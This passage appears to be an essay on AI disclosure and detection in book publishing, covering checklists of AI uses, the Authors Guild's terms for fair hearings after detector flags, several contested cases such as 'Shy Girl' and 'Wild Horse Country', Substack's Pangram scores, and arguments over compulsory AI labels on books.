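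The novelist's credit on the copyright page might read: "The author used a chatbot for research and used grammar software throughout. A model reworded one paragraph in chapter 12." This wording is harder to misread than "AI-assisted", though it could still reduce her sales.

The equivalent between author and publisher is a checklist of AI uses. A blog post, *How to avoid AI disasters like “Shy Girl”*, proposes that every publisher require one. Its items include cleaning up citations, generating headings, brainstorming and generating text for publication, and only the last would count against the author. The post argues that authors who can safely declare ordinary uses will feel less need to deceive. Mediabistro, a careers site for media workers, makes a similar point about new guidelines for ghostwriters: it considers a checklist of AI uses far more productive in a contract negotiation than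 a vague "no AI" clause.

Jerry Falade and his agents, for example, may have disagreed partly about what counted as using AI. A form with separate boxes for research, grammar, rewriting and drafting would have given both sides the same record of what he said about each, though it wouldn't have stopped anyone from lying.

### What the Authors Guild asks of publishers

Publishers also need a procedure for handling allegations that an author broke the rules. The Authors Guild set out minimum terms in May 2026, when it reported its test of AI detectors. It said publishers should never rely on the tools alone, and should disclose their methods, keep checking how accurate their software is, and give authors "a fair and full opportunity to defend themselves". The Guild added that cancelling a contract because of accusations or detector scores alone would be a material breach.

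The demand to disclose methods follows from that test, in which some detectors cleared the Guild's own articles and another rated them mostly AI. An author who hears only that "a detector" flagged her book can't judge how reliable the result is.

That autumn the Authors Guild published a separate guide, *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026), on using detectors and dealing with undisclosed AI use. It starts from authors' fear of wrongful accusation and notes that publishers have already cancelled several books, but it also asks authors to be transparent. Most publishing contracts include the author's promise that the work is original, and according to the Guild's advice to authors, more than a trivial amount of generated text breaks that promise. When it announced the latest version, the Guild warned that knowingly leaving AI-generated material out of a copyright application can amount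 to fraud.

On the Guild's reading, an author who hides AI-generated text breaches the contract, and so does a publisher who cancels because of an AI-detection score. In a dispute, which of them is in breach depends on how the author wrote the book, which often neither can prove.

Publishers and agents have met these demands unevenly:

| Book | Evidence behind the decision | The author's chance to reply |
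|---|---|---|
| *Shy Girl* | Hachette's own long review, after readers' complaints and detector results | Ballard had none, in Thad McIlroy's view |
| *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* | An editor's doubts and answers the agents found inconsistent | The agents say they questioned Falade; he says nobody asked about AI |
| *C'était ça ou mourir* | An external analysis, AI tags in working files and false assurances | About a month, with the publisher's help at first |
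| *Wild Horse Country* | A publisher's Pangram check | The author gave her agent drafts and notes, without success |

Boréal came closest to what the Guild describes. It looked for evidence beyond the prose and gave Orélien time to answer, though he says it gave him almost no notice of its final decision.

The Guild's terms apply least to the case of Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's *Wild Horse Country*. Friedman (2026) recounts in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing About Authors’ AI Use* that a British publisher, reportedly Penguin Random House's Cornerstone imprint, ran the manuscript through Pangram and raised suspicions with her agent. Mertens produced 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans, but the agent still dropped her. The Guild's breach-of-contract argument would hardly help her, because a publisher that is only considering a manuscript has signed no contract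 to break, so authors have the least protection at the stage when they are most exposed.

No one has tested the argument in court either. Friedman points out that such cases are slow and expensive, that an author would face a painful search through her files, and that no organisation with lawyers seems to be offering to take one on. The Guild does offer legal help to members who are falsely accused.

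#### What a fair hearing could examine

Writers were outraged that a detector score had outweighed Mertens's drafts, but Friedman thinks the drafts could never have settled the matter. She describes a writer who is stuck on a book, loads all the notes and early versions into a chatbot, and asks it to repair a plot hole or fix the pacing throughout. This writer has a long trail of genuine drafts and also a manuscript full of generated text. Good notes make the model more useful, so the people with the best records may be among those who get the most from AI.

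In a hypothetical case, a detector has flagged 99 manuscripts, 9 of them by innocent authors, and 90% of innocent authors can produce convincing drafts.

| AI users who also have convincing drafts | Flagged authors with drafts | Innocent among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 17 | about 8 (47%) |
| 60% | about 62 | about 8 (13%) |

Asking for drafts is worth the trouble if few AI users have them, because an author who produces them is then about as likely to be innocent as not. If most AI users have drafts, producing them barely changes how likely the author is to be innocent. Friedman argues that publishing is moving towards the second case, so she advises authors against building a special paper trail. She also notes that early versions may have hurt Orélien, since Boréal found evidence of AI use in them.

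Her conclusion that such records prove little is right about a folder of drafts handed over in bulk, but a publisher can ask narrower questions at a hearing. Friedman explains that Pangram marks particular passages, and may rate chapter 17 as entirely human and chapter 30 as entirely AI. The publisher could send the author the flagged passages and ask about each one. The author might show that chapter 30 was in a file she emailed to a friend before ChatGPT existed, or she might discover that a freelance editor had rewritten it, which is close to what Mia Ballard says happened to her.

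The wording of the question matters too. Friedman suggests that an editor might say, "I can tell AI has been involved in some way," and ask the author to explain how. This is a courteous invitation to be honest if the author did use AI, but an author whom the software wrongly flagged because of her style will hear that the editor has already decided she used it. Asking which tools she used on the flagged passages, and who else worked on them, would also let her admit to using AI, without assuming that she did.

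Some complaints don't require a finding about AI. Orna Ross, director of the Alliance of Independent Authors, gives the example of Matt Goodwin's *Suicide of a Nation* in Lynch (2026), *The detection wars*. Critics alleged that the book's references contained dubious quotations and other signs of ChatGPT, and Goodwin denied that AI had written the text. Ross treats this as a dispute about accuracy and sourcing, which publishers had standards for long before chatbots. A false quotation is a fault whoever produced it, and anyone can check it. This approach doesn't help with a novel, which usually has no quotations or sources to check.

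#### When the platform publishes the score

Substack's procedure does not include a hearing. In the summer of 2026 it built Pangram into its newsletter platform, and readers can now get a score for how likely it is that a person wrote a post. Ross complains that Substack did this without consulting its writers or offering a meaningful way to opt out, and asks what the score measures. A Substack spokesperson told 404 Media that the tools exist to give readers more context, don't penalise AI-assisted writing and don't affect how easily readers find a post.

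Substack also encourages writers to publish a statement headed "How I make this", explaining how they use AI or that they don't. This lets them respond to accusations, which the accused novelists mostly had no place to do. But the reader sees a statement from a writer with something to lose next to a percentage from software, and has no way to tell which is right. If Ross is right that the company has set no guardrails, no one at Substack will review the evidence and withdraw a wrong score.

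An opinion piece in The Bookseller goes further, arguing that publishing should not rely entirely on catching people who use AI, because detection will one day stop working. It compares AI to Photoshop, which caused arguments about authenticity when it entered cover design and is now routine. The warning about detection is sound, given how quickly humanizers and detectors overtake each other. The comparison is less convincing, since some readers buy novels because a person wrote them, while few ever bought one because its cover was made without Photoshop.

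### Whether labels should be compulsory

Some creators oppose compulsory public labels because a label can segregate the people who carry it. The novelist's book would have the same label as one that a model wrote in an afternoon, and readers avoiding that kind of book would avoid hers too. Labels can also distort how people judge unlabelled work. LeeYouk cites an experiment in which labelling generated images made people more sceptical of true claims that carried a label, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. By the same logic, a compulsory label would give some unlabelled books credibility they hadn't earned.

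Supporters of disclosure reply that buyers are entitled to know what they are paying for, even if some will judge it unfairly. When the Authors Guild launched its certification mark, it said readers have a right to know whether a person or AI wrote a text (Publishers Weekly, *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program*, 2025). The Guild is lobbying for a law to make disclosure compulsory, and it hopes Amazon will start showing buyers what authors now report privately.

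The two sides are closer than they sound. The right that the Guild defends covers substantial use. The Guild asks authors to tell readers when an appreciable amount of the text is AI-generated, or when they follow a detailed outline of plot and characters that a model made. It sees no need to disclose brainstorming or copyediting. The novelist would therefore tell her publisher about one paragraph but would not tell her readers. A compulsory label with that threshold would segregate far fewer people than one that covered any use. The two sides still disagree about intermediate cases, such as a novel in which a model smoothed every page.

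How much a label sets books apart also depends on how the shop uses it. A line in the product description informs buyers who have already found the book, while a filter that hides labelled books, or a recommendation system that ranks them lower, can keep buyers from finding it. Creators who object to segregation have a much stronger case against the filter than against the line of text, though a filter that readers turn on themselves is harder to call unfair.

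Compulsory disclosure also works only as well as the checking behind it. LeeYouk reports an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which researchers uploaded material carrying standard technical signals of AI origin. Only 61% of the uploads received a label, and the platforms commonly removed the signals. Text copied into a manuscript carries no such signals. A compulsory label on novels would therefore depend almost entirely on authors' honesty, and the novelist who mentioned her paragraph could be labelled while an author who generated thirty chapters and denied it would not.
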